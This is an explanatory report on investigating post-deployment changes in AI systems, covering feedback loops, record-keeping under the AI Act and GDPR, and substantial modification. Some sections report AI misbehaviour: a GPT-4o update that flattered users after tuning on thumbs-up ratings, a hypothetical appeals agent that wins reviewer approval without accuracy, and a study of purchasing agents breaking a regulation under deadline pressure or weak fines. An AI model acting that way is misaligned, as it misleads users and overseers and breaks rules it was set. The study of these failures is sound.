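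They found a similar feedback loop in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but does not remove it. They propose giving less weight to crimes discovered in places where police were already likely to go. This work shows how the loop operates in a model, but an investigator would need local records to show that it happened in a particular city.

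In lending, a growing gap between who applies and who appears in the training data is a sign that the model's own refusals are shaping the data it learns from. A recession may change both groups, but it doesn't by itself explain why one group keeps applying while new repayment records for that group become scarce. The direct test is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse.

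Suppose the invented bank would normally refuse 3,000 applicants a month, for whom the model predicts an average default rate of 30%. If the bank instead approves a random 1% of them, it will have made 180 of these loans after six months. If 36 of those borrowers eventually default, the rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The model's 30% prediction was therefore too high, even though its predictions may have looked accurate for the loans already in the bank's records. Without such a sample, an investigator could look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. That evidence is weaker, because another lender chose those borrowers and set different terms.

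### Applicants who adjust to the model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the problem as a game. An institution, called the Jury, chooses a decision rule. A Contestant who knows something about the rule then changes their attributes, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original attributes, so it has to anticipate these changes. For one natural class of cost functions, the paper gives efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy. For general cost functions, it proves that finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

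Perdomo and colleagues simulated this game with real credit data and invented applicant responses. Applicants could change features such as the number of open credit lines, but not their age. Under the paper's assumptions about costs, each applicant shifts a changeable feature in proportion to its weight in the model. An investigator can look for this pattern, because there is no particular reason for an ordinary change in the population to follow the model's weights.

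Suppose version 8 gave much more weight to open credit lines than version 7 did. If the bank's applicants then start closing credit lines, and applicants to a lender with a different model do not, the bank's applicants are probably adjusting to the new version. If both groups change together, the economy is a more likely explanation. Other signs of adjustment are clusters of applicants just above a cut-off and stated incomes that increasingly differ from tax records.

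A poor match between applicants' changes and the system's weights doesn't rule out strategic behaviour. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people's strategic changes differ substantially from those of the perfectly rational applicant in the standard model. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) points to models in which people learn imperfectly or from one another. For example, applicants who follow a mistaken tip on a web forum may change a feature that hardly affects their score.

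The investigator also has to separate gaming from improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that the classical theory treats every response as manipulation, which changes a person's features but not their underlying qualification. In the loan case, the investigator can compare repayment. If people who closed credit lines default as often as similar people who left them open, closing the lines only improved their scores. If they default less, some of them may really have become safer borrowers, though more careful people may also be more likely to close credit lines.

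A bank's validation report from before deployment is weak evidence about how a model performs once applicants have responded to it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) used a public credit dataset to test a method that gives each prediction a range meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated the method on historical data and then simulated applicants who manipulated their features. As the manipulation grew stronger, the share of outcomes inside the ranges fell well below 90%. Retraining with fresh calibration data largely restored it but made the ranges wider.

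The bank's response to gaming can create a new complaint. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that when an institution makes its rule more cautious to protect itself, honest people who deserve approval may have to meet a stricter standard. If the invented bank raised its cut-off because it suspected manipulation, an honest applicant could be refused a loan over what others did. The bank should then be able to show what evidence of manipulation it had.

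### The objection that this is ordinary data drift

A bank might reply that populations always change, that engineers have long called this data drift or concept drift, and that retraining is the normal response. This reply has some merit. Perdomo and colleagues describe concept drift as the more general phenomenon because it covers changes from any source. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, treat drift that a model causes as one kind of concept drift and call drift from other sources "intrinsic".

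The objection fails because here the organisation's own decisions cause the change. The invented bank chose to tie interest rates to the score and could choose otherwise, but it has no such choice about a recession. Retraining after a recession updates the model to reflect a change that would have happened anyway. In the loan case, retraining builds the effect of the bank's interest rates into the next version of the model, which then justifies higher rates.

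Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish drift caused by a system's own predictions from other drift. They built a detector that can. For some cases, it replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned by a fixed pattern, which it reverses at regular intervals. If cases of one kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably causing the change. In 50 simulations of 100,000 cases for each setting, the detector found such drift more reliably when the intervals were longer, and less reliably when the deployed model handled more of the cases. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without such drift, which is too many for a finding of fault to rest on this test alone.

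A lender can fairly object that nobody has shown how large these effects are in real lending. Most of the credit studies here use simulated responses, and the half-point effect in the loan case is invented. Gower-Winter and Krempl know of no dataset built to study how predictions change outcomes. An investigator should therefore measure the effect at the bank in question and allow that a recession and a feedback loop may each explain part of the rise. Showing that the bank caused a change also doesn't establish that it could have foreseen the change or was at fault.

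### Tuning on user approval

The credit model learns from repayment, which is at least a fact about the world, whereas the appeals agent learns from reviewers' approval.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In May, OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that previously limited flattery.

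OpenAI's standard tests of the new version of GPT-4o had looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. The case shows why a trial that measures approval can't reveal a fault that comes from rewarding approval. GPT-4o is an old model now, and current models may behave differently.

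Suppose reviewers at the invented bank accepted 70% of the agent's drafts in March and 85% in June. The investigator could have the March and June versions of the agent each write drafts for the same set of closed appeals. A separate panel would decide those appeals without seeing any draft. If both versions' drafts agree with the panel equally often, the agent has become better at winning acceptance without becoming more accurate. Because both versions handle the same appeals, a change in the applicants cannot explain the result.

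Reviewers may have changed instead. To check this, the investigator can mix March drafts with newer ones and give them to the June reviewers without saying which is which. If the reviewers also accept 85% of the March drafts, the more likely cause is their workload or instructions. The investigator can also submit the same appeal twice, once with a note that the reviewer is inclined to refuse and once with the opposite note. If the recommendation changes to match the note, the system is responding to the reviewer's opinion and not the applicant's file.

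It would also help to have a record of what the tuning rewarded. Gilbert and colleagues propose such documents, called Reward Reports.

### Behaviour that shifts with context or memory

An agent's behaviour can also change without retraining, when its instructions, its stored notes or the documents it reads change. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret the AI Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering all these changes. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

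*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a few words can change a model's behaviour. Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company and choose among five suppliers of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and delivered later. The assistant's instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size and likelihood of the fine, and the social signals around it, and ran each combination 25 times. Because models may behave differently when they detect a test, the researchers placed the task in an ordinary office chat to make it look less like one.

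Across the basic combinations of wording and fines, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. Some effects within a single model were larger:

- Gemini 3 Flash always followed the rule when the wording was a plain command. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. With a large and likely fine, it returned to 100%.
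- Under neutral wording with the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. After a notice that a similar company had been fined, it complied 92% of the time.
- News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two of the twelve models.
- When an employee pleaded an urgent deadline, under neutral wording with the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time. An instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100%.

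The result for Gemini resembles a known effect in people, who may treat a fine as a price. Based on the researchers' estimate of the odds, the expected fine was about $480, while the cheapest certified supplier cost an extra $2,400.

These results come from a simulation of one kind of purchase, and ten of the twelve models were open-weight models, which companies can run themselves. Other models may respond differently. With 25 runs, a measured rate near 50% is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so small differences between individual combinations may be due to chance. The drop from 100% to 34% is too large to be chance. An investigator therefore cannot assume that an agent with the same version number behaved the same way under different instructions.

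A change of this kind often begins abruptly, on the day someone edits the instructions, or affects only one branch or one reviewer. A change in the applicants would usually be more gradual and appear across the bank. The agent's written reasoning may also reveal the cause. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 rule-breaking choices and found that the reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of them. In the other 4%, it recommended an uncertified supplier on price, quality or delivery without mentioning the rule, so a search of the reasoning will miss some cases.

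To test whether context caused the change, the investigator holds the file and the version fixed and changes one piece of context at a time. Suppose a manager at the bank added a line to the agent's instructions in June, asking it to clear the backlog by Friday. The investigator would run the June appeals many times with and without that line. If the agent recommends upholding far more refusals with the line in place, the manager's instruction is a cause, and the bank can't attribute the change to the vendor's retraining.

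Stored memory needs a similar comparison, between the agent with its June memory and the same agent with that memory cleared. There is less research on this, because Okamoto and colleagues tested only short conversations and left lasting memory to future work. The bank must also have saved the memory as it stood on the day of each recommendation. Otherwise, if the agent has since overwritten it, a rerun shows only how the agent behaves with its current memory.

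## Reconstructing the version that made the decision

In the invented loan case, an investigator can compare versions 7 and 10 only if somebody kept version 7. By the time the applicant appeals in June, the vendor has replaced the model three times, and the bank may have changed its cut-off too. The investigator has to rebuild the conditions of the March refusal from records, and should find out early which records still exist, because the bank or the vendor may soon delete some.

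### What the investigator has to recover

Reconstructing a decision made with a conventional credit model requires fairly few records. The model's weights (its trained parameters) turn an applicant's data into a score, the bank compares the score with a threshold, and an employee may step in before the bank sends its decision. A rerun therefore requires the weights, the code that converts an application into model inputs, the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, and the threshold. Checking the result requires the logged score and a record of what the employee did. Without the cut-off date of the training data, nobody can tell which of the bank's own past decisions the model had learned from, though a rerun doesn't require that date.

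The appeals agent's drafts depend on its instructions (the prompt), stored memory, tools and what those tools returned, as well as on the model, so saving the model alone is not enough. Suppose the agent looked up the applicant at a credit agency on 12 June and found a missed payment, which the agency removed as an error in July. An investigator who reruns the same agent in September gets the corrected record, and perhaps the opposite recommendation. The investigator can reproduce the June draft only if the bank stored the agency's original response as well as the agent.

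Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so one rerun is weak evidence. If the agent recommends upholding the refusal in all of 20 reruns under the restored conditions, the investigator can be 95% confident that it would recommend something else less than about 14% of the time. With 100 identical recommendations, that limit falls to about 3%.

Often the bank can't save the model, because another company hosts and updates it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, developed a compliance checklist with teams at a bank. They warn that an update to a third-party model can make an applicant's score inconsistent. They suggest keeping evidence such as prompt templates, version-control procedures, and logs of inputs and outputs. If the supplier has retired the June model, the stored draft may be the only direct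 evidence of what the agent recommended.

The draft and the decision need separate records. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish the treatment a doctor ordered from the treatment the patient received. In lending, the equivalent is to store the agent's draft, the reviewer's edits and the letter the bank sent.

### Logs and documentation under the AI Act

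Article 12 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's post-market monitoring, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. These purposes do not include reconstructing a decision about a particular person. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum that logs must contain, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit scoring, so a log could arguably satisfy Article 12 without containing the applicant's inputs or the decision threshold.

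Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, possibly for longer. In the loan case, the rule for financial institutions would cover the bank, but not the vendor if it is an ordinary software company.

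Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for longer, until ten years after the system reaches the market. Under Article 11, the provider must write this documentation before supplying the system and keep it up to date. It includes the system's version and relation to earlier versions, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and dated and signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

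Even ten years of documentation may not make a rerun possible, because the Act does not expressly require the provider to keep the weights of every version. The retention period may also be too short for later versions. If a system retrained every month counts as the same system throughout, the ten years start with its first version, and the documentation of a version released nine years later must be kept for only one year.

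These records are mainly for authorities. Article 21 obliges the provider to give them to a competent authority on a reasoned request, and the authority must treat them as confidential. None of these articles entitles the applicant to a copy. For credit models, the duties apply only from 2 December 2027.

### Six months and the length of a dispute

Suppose version 7 refused the applicant on 10 March and the six-month minimum applies. The applicant appeals in June, receives the bank's answer in August and goes to an ombudsman in October. Whoever held the log could have deleted it in September. EU rules on out-of-court consumer disputes then generally give the ombudsman 90 days from the date it has the complete file.

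Courts take longer. The applicant in the SCHUFA case asked the credit agency for information in July 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. The case then had to go back to the German court. Germany's ordinary limitation period is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim. Someone who was refused a loan in March 2028 could therefore sue as late as December 2031, more than three years after the minimum period for keeping the logs ended.

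But six months is only the minimum, and the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. An investigator can argue that, for credit decisions, it must cover the time applicants normally have to challenge them. No court has settled this, so it is safer to ask the bank and the vendor in writing, on the first day of the inquiry, to preserve everything connected with the March refusal.

### Records that the applicant can obtain

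Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their personal data and to information about its source and recipients. For decisions under Article 22, they are also entitled to information about the logic involved. The bank normally has one month to answer and can take two more for complex requests. An applicant who asks soon after the refusal should have an answer well before six months have passed.

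The copy should include the application data, the score, and anything the bank received from a credit agency. It may also include staff notes. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's remarks on a loan file are similar. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but usually not who they were. Those dates could show a refused applicant that nobody opened the file before the refusal.

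The right doesn't extend to the model's weights or to other applicants' files, so the applicant can discover that the bank had the wrong income on record but can't test whether the error changed the result. The right is also of little use once the bank has deleted the data. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the organisation no longer needs it. An applicant who expects a dispute would benefit from invoking it when requesting a copy.

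### Staff who do not know that the system changed

The bank's employees may have been working from an outdated understanding of the model. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines this problem. Update opacity occurs when expert users can't explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Nobody may have recorded the reason, or the record may be in a document that staff never see. Even staff who have the document may find it too technical or have no time to use it.

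One hypothetical example is a hospital system that recommends whether to treat stroke patients on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. After eight months, new firmware on the hospital's scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly and stays within the limits of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it is supplied. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often.

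Four days after the update, a doctor who hasn't heard about the change keeps a patient under observation when the patient should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can prove that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can prove that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can prove that the doctor knew about the change.

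Ferrario and Hatherley don't want providers to announce every update, because staff would stop reading the notices. They propose a threshold. At each update the provider measures a set of qualities, such as accuracy and stability across groups, and sorts the results into broad levels. A change of level calls for escalation, such as withdrawing the update or reassessing the system. While the level stays the same, the provider discloses the update if

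Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ measures the difference between them, and ε is the threshold. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute changes.

Suppose the invented bank sets ε at 5 percentage points. A new version's accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, while its refusal rate for applicants over 65 rises from 25% to 40%. If the bank measures only accuracy, the difference is 1 point and staff receive no notice. If it also measures refusals of older applicants, the total difference is 16 points and staff are notified. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on which measurements the bank chooses. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measurements or thresholds, and they leave tests of how disclosure works in practice to future research.

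The fixed baseline can also hide a large change between consecutive versions. If the refusal rate for older applicants is 25% at deployment, 21% in one version and 29% in the next, each later version is only 4 points from the baseline. Staff would get no notice, even though the rate rose by 8 points between those two versions. Comparing each version with its predecessor as well would catch this.

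In the hospital example, doctors would see a short notice on the screen where they make the decision, warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. Managers would get a summary, and auditors would get the full record. Recipients would acknowledge the notice, which gives an investigator evidence of who was told and when. An acknowledgement is weak evidence of understanding, since people click through notices without reading them. If the provider sends no notice because it judged that a change fell below the threshold, it must document that judgement and answer for it.

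### Reward Reports

A log records what a system did, but an investigator also needs to know what its designers wanted and which problems they expected. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for recording this. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, goals, relationship to institutions and affected people, implementation, evaluation and maintenance.

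The template's section on goals covers what the system optimises, why the designers chose those measures, which other measures they monitor without rewarding, and which failures have already occurred in similar systems. Elsewhere, the template covers how often the system retrains, where the data come from and how people can contest a decision. A report on the invented appeals agent would have stated that the tuning rewarded acceptance by reviewers, and should have listed the risk to accuracy.

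Two older kinds of document record some of this information. Model cards describe a trained model's performance and recommended uses, and datasheets describe what a dataset contains and how it was collected. A company could issue a new model card with every version, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that the cards would still omit why the designers chose their learning method and what evidence would make them reconsider. A Reward Report has a changelog, which gives the date of each update, the reason for it and what the designers have learned since the last report. An investigator could use it to see whether the vendor had noticed a problem before March.

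The earlier white paper by Gilbert, Dean, Zick and Lambert connects three kinds of feedback with branches of law:

- Control feedback is the system's reaction to what it observes, under a rule that stays the same. The white paper links it to antitrust law, because a company whose system directs a whole city's traffic, for example, could gain control of a market.
- Behavioural feedback changes the rule itself, as when a system learns from its results. The link is to liability, because a report written in advance can help to establish which harms the designers could have foreseen.
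- Exogenous feedback is a change in the surrounding world in response to the system. The link is to administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers.

The link to liability is the most useful of the three. In the loan case, the monthly retraining is behavioural feedback, and a report that predicted its effects would be evidence of what the vendor foresaw. The prospect of such evidence also gives companies a reason to write as little as possible. The third link fits the loan case poorly because administrative law rarely governs a private bank's lending, although defaults caused by the bank's own interest rates are exogenous feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote mainly about US law and public infrastructure, so an investigator elsewhere should treat the scheme as a set of suggestions.

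There is little sign that anyone outside the team that proposed Reward Reports has adopted them. The published examples come from that team and cover Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot (with help from Meta's designers), a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. No regulator is known to require the reports, and no lender or public agency is known to keep one for a working system.

The Reward Reports template also doesn't track a system's performance on key measures over time. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), one of whom led the original proposal, concede this in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*. They suggest adding regular snapshots on standard measures, informed by users' complaints. Even without a completed report, an investigator can ask the vendor the template's questions.

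### Rerunning version 7

The table lists what a full reconstruction of the invented case requires and what the investigator can do if a record is missing.

| Record | Likely holder | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7's weights and the code that prepares its inputs | Vendor | Compare the logged scores of similar March applicants. Retraining on the March data gives only an approximation |
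| Training data and cut-off date | Vendor | The rerun still works, but the influence of the bank's earlier decisions on the score stays unknown |
| The applicant's inputs on the day | Bank, credit agency | Rebuild them from payslips and other documents, and test every plausible value |
| Approval threshold | Bank | If staff overruled no scores, it lies between the highest refused and the lowest approved score of that period |
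| Logged score and outcome | Bank or vendor | The rerun produces a score, but there is no original to check it against |
| The employee's actions in March | Bank | See whether refusals that month followed low scores almost without exception |
| The agent's model version, prompt, memory and tool results in June | Bank, model supplier | The stored draft is still evidence of the recommendation, but its cause stays uncertain |
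| The agent's draft and the reviewer's edits | Bank | The final letter is evidence of the outcome, but not of who shaped it |

Before relying on a rebuilt version 7, the investigator should run it on other March applications, say 500, for which the bank logged a score. If it reproduces every score, the reconstruction is very probably sound. If 30 scores differ and all 30 belong to self-employed applicants, the code for irregular incomes is probably wrong, but the result for an applicant with a regular salary may still hold.

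A missing input matters less if the decision would be the same for every value it could plausibly have had. Suppose the bank has lost the income figure it used, and the applicant's payslips suggest an income between €2,300 and €2,500 a month. If version 7 refuses the loan at every income in that range, any recorded figure within it would have led to the same result. If it approves the loan above €2,420, the investigator can't tell whether a wrong figure caused the refusal.

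The applicant shouldn't have to bear that uncertainty alone. The GDPR requires the bank to be able to show that it followed the law's principles, including accuracy, so a missing figure counts against the bank on whether it complied. The gap doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, so an investigator can report that the bank failed to keep a necessary record and leave open whether the loan should have been granted.

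### How much to keep

Storage is a weak excuse for not keeping a credit model's old versions and the applications they assessed. If each version is 100 megabytes and each application 50 kilobytes, the invented bank's 12 versions and 120,000 applications a year need about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A large language model can need hundreds of gigabytes per copy, although the bank could keep one base copy and store only each month's changes. Keeping old software working probably costs more than the storage.

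Privacy is a stronger objection. The training data contain the repayment histories of thousands of people who have no dispute with the bank, and the agent's memory may include details about other customers. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. A reasonable compromise is to keep each version's weights and the record of each decision for as long as people can challenge the decision. The bank and the vendor could delete the training data sooner, or replace names with codes, unless someone complains. Early deletion would make some questions about feedback impossible to answer.

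The vendor could also give the bank a digital fingerprint of each version on release. This is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It contains no personal data, and the bank could use it to detect whether the vendor later presented a different model as version 7.

Trade secrets justify restricting who sees the records but not destroying them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy against an access request must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An independent expert could likewise rerun version 7 on the vendor's premises and disclose only the results.

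This is harder when the secrets belong to the supplier of an underlying language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the AI Act entitles companies that build on such a model only to high-level documentation, while authorities receive the detailed version. A company can therefore be legally responsible for a high-risk system without being able to document how its main component changed. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The provider can use that agreement to require notice before a supplier changes or retires a model, so that it can run its tests while the old version still exists.

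## Judging whether the change needed a new assessment

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before supplying it, so the assessment covers the system as it was then. In the invented loan case, the vendor assessed version 1, but version 7 refused the applicant. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. For credit scoring, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. It also decides whether a later change calls for another one, so an investigator has to check that decision.

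### The test in the AI Act

Article 3(23), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, defines a substantial modification in one long sentence. Together with Article 25, it gives an investigator four questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment? A foreseen change is not a substantial modification.
2. Did an unforeseen change affect the system's compliance with the Act's technical requirements, which include data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness? If so, it is substantial.
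3. Did an unforeseen change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? That also makes it substantial, even if the system performs as well as before.
4. Who made the change? A bank that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and must arrange the new assessment.

Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the system stays with its current deployer and nobody sells it again.

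"Affected" is the hardest word to apply. Any retraining changes accuracy a little, so on a literal reading every unforeseen update would count. A vendor could argue instead that a change affects compliance only when the system fails a requirement. The Act's preamble supports a middle position, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. No court has ruled on this yet, but a workable reading is that the provider needs a new assessment once its old test results no longer show that the system meets the requirements.

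*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the test to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding guide to product law. Under the Blue Guide, a change makes a product new if the change wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment, it alters the hazard or raises the risk, and somebody then supplies the product or puts it into use. The provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment can cost much less than the first.

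Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series that includes this paper. Such companies have an interest in keeping reassessments rare, though CERRE says the paper's views are the author's alone.

CERRE distinguishes changes to the model, to the surrounding system (such as its tools, data sources and instructions), to its safeguards, and to how the organisation oversees it. An investigator should ask about all four, because a vendor's list of model versions wouldn't show that the bank had halved the time its reviewers spend on each file.

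As of early October 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and a July copy of the Commission's page *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them.

The nearest model is a similar test in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Under draft guidance on that law, the test is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. The European Commission has since issued practical guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. This guidance concerns security, so it can't settle how much a credit model's accuracy may change.

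### Changes that the provider planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after supply. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exception covers changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance". Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of both kinds of change, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

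It is therefore not enough for the vendor to write that it will retrain the model every month, because that describes the change to the system but not the change in performance. Suppose the vendor instead commits in the documentation to retraining on the latest 24 months of repayments with the same inputs, and to releasing a version only if its refusal rate on a fixed set of test files stays within 3 percentage points of version 1's. A version whose rate differs by 2 points is a pre-determined change, but one that differs by 6 points is not, and the investigator then asks whether it affected compliance.

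A model that engineers retrain and release every month may not count as one that "continues to learn". The preamble describes systems that continue to learn as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, which fits a system that updates itself better than one that changes only when engineers release a new version. This question matters less because Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for every kind of system. Either way, the plan has to date from the original assessment, so a vendor can't write one after the applicant complains.

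### The duty to limit feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires developers of the same group of systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

A vendor that wants the exception for learning systems in Article 43(4) without the accompanying duty in Article 15(4) would have to argue that its model continues to learn under the first provision but not the second, although both use the same words. An investigator can reasonably refuse to accept the two claims together.

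The duty clearly covers a model that refuses too many people with irregular incomes, which leaves few repayment records for correcting the error. It less clearly covers the interest-rate loop, in which high predicted risk leads to high rates and so to more defaults. Each version of the model in that example predicts accurately from its training data, and the vendor could deny that its outputs are "biased". But those outputs raise the measured risk of a group that was safer before the bank used them. That is close to the harm the provision describes, so a careful vendor would treat the loop as covered.

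An unforeseen change that strengthens a feedback loop can be a substantial modification, because Article 15(4) is one of the Act's technical requirements. Suppose the vendor assessed its model for approving or refusing loans, and the bank later starts using the score to set interest rates. The bank has then created the loop without changing the model. It has arguably also changed the intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the context and conditions of use.

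The words "as far as possible" allow for loops that nobody can remove. Unlike a vendor that never looked for a loop, one that measured the loop, made the model predict risk at a stated interest rate and recommended approving a small random sample of applicants would have a good defence.

### Four changes to a hiring system

In CERRE's first example, a retailer buys a hiring system that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance-review data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider.

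CERRE also describes four smaller changes, which it presents as less clear. The table applies the test to each of them.

| Change | Who makes it | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use, for all of the company's vacancies | Retailer | Substantial if the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level jobs |
| Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Not substantial if the vendor planned it and set limits on the results. Otherwise it depends on how accuracy changes, including for different groups |
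| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist, set in the vendor's own interface | Retailer | Not substantial within the range of settings that the vendor assessed. Uncertain outside it |
| A newer underlying language model, with a significant effect on accuracy | Vendor | Substantial unless the vendor planned and assessed the replacement |

CERRE considers wider use within a single listed purpose ambiguous. The answer in the table is stricter because the vendor assessed the system against a competency profile for entry-level jobs. Nobody has tested whether a system that picks good shop assistants can also rank accountants. If the vendor had described the purpose as ranking applicants for any job, using the system to rank accountants would not be a modification, but the vendor would have had to test that use from the start.

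After retraining, overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy rises for men and falls by the same amount for women. The retailer would therefore need results for each group to see that compliance may be affected.

The scoring weights in CERRE's example are settings that determine how much each criterion counts, not the parameters inside the model. If HR triples the weight on unbroken employment, people who took time off to care for children will fall in the ranking, even though the code and training data are the same. A vendor that offers a setting can be expected to foresee that customers will use it, so it should have assessed the whole range it offers or blocked the part it didn't assess.

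A clause in the documentation that permits "model upgrades" is weak evidence that the vendor foresaw the replacement, because the vendor couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet. However, before release it could have specified the tests that any replacement must pass and the scores it must reach.

### A permitted update that harms other systems

CERRE's hospital example involves four systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or major complications. System B uses that rating when advising on the anaesthetic dose. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with tighter alarm thresholds for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

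A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C were designed around the old ratings. Suppose A used to rate 30 of every 100 patients as high-risk and now rates 20. The ten who move to a lower rating get looser alarm thresholds on the ward, so if one of them deteriorates, C may warn the nurses too late. D may then plan that patient's discharge too early.

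If an investigator applies the test to each system separately, none of the four needed a new assessment, because A's vendor planned its change and nobody changed the other three. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat such linked systems as one system for classification. If the same approach applied to modifications, the update would be an unforeseen change to the combined system. But nobody assessed the combined system for conformity, so the investigator has no baseline for judging the change. The hospital connected the systems, so it might count as the provider of the combined system, although it can't inspect the inner workings of any of them.

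The monitoring duty in Article 72 is more useful here, because it includes, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems. C's vendor should therefore watch for changes in the ratings C receives. A's vendor could also have promised in its change plan to warn the hospital and to run old patient records through the whole chain before each release.

An investigator who finds that C failed should ask for the update history of every system that feeds it. The same applies when a bank's credit model uses a credit agency's score, since the agency may revise its formula without telling the model's vendor.

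### When an updated system is still the same system

Providers may defend an update by insisting that the system is still the same. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a criterion for checking that claim. It comes from the philosophy of artefacts, where a classic puzzle is whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On Ferrario's account, the parts don't settle the matter. An AI system remains the same between two dates if all of the following stay the same:

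- its function, meaning what its designers built it to do
- its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of commitments that define proper functioning in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- its trustworthiness level, which summarises how well it meets those commitments

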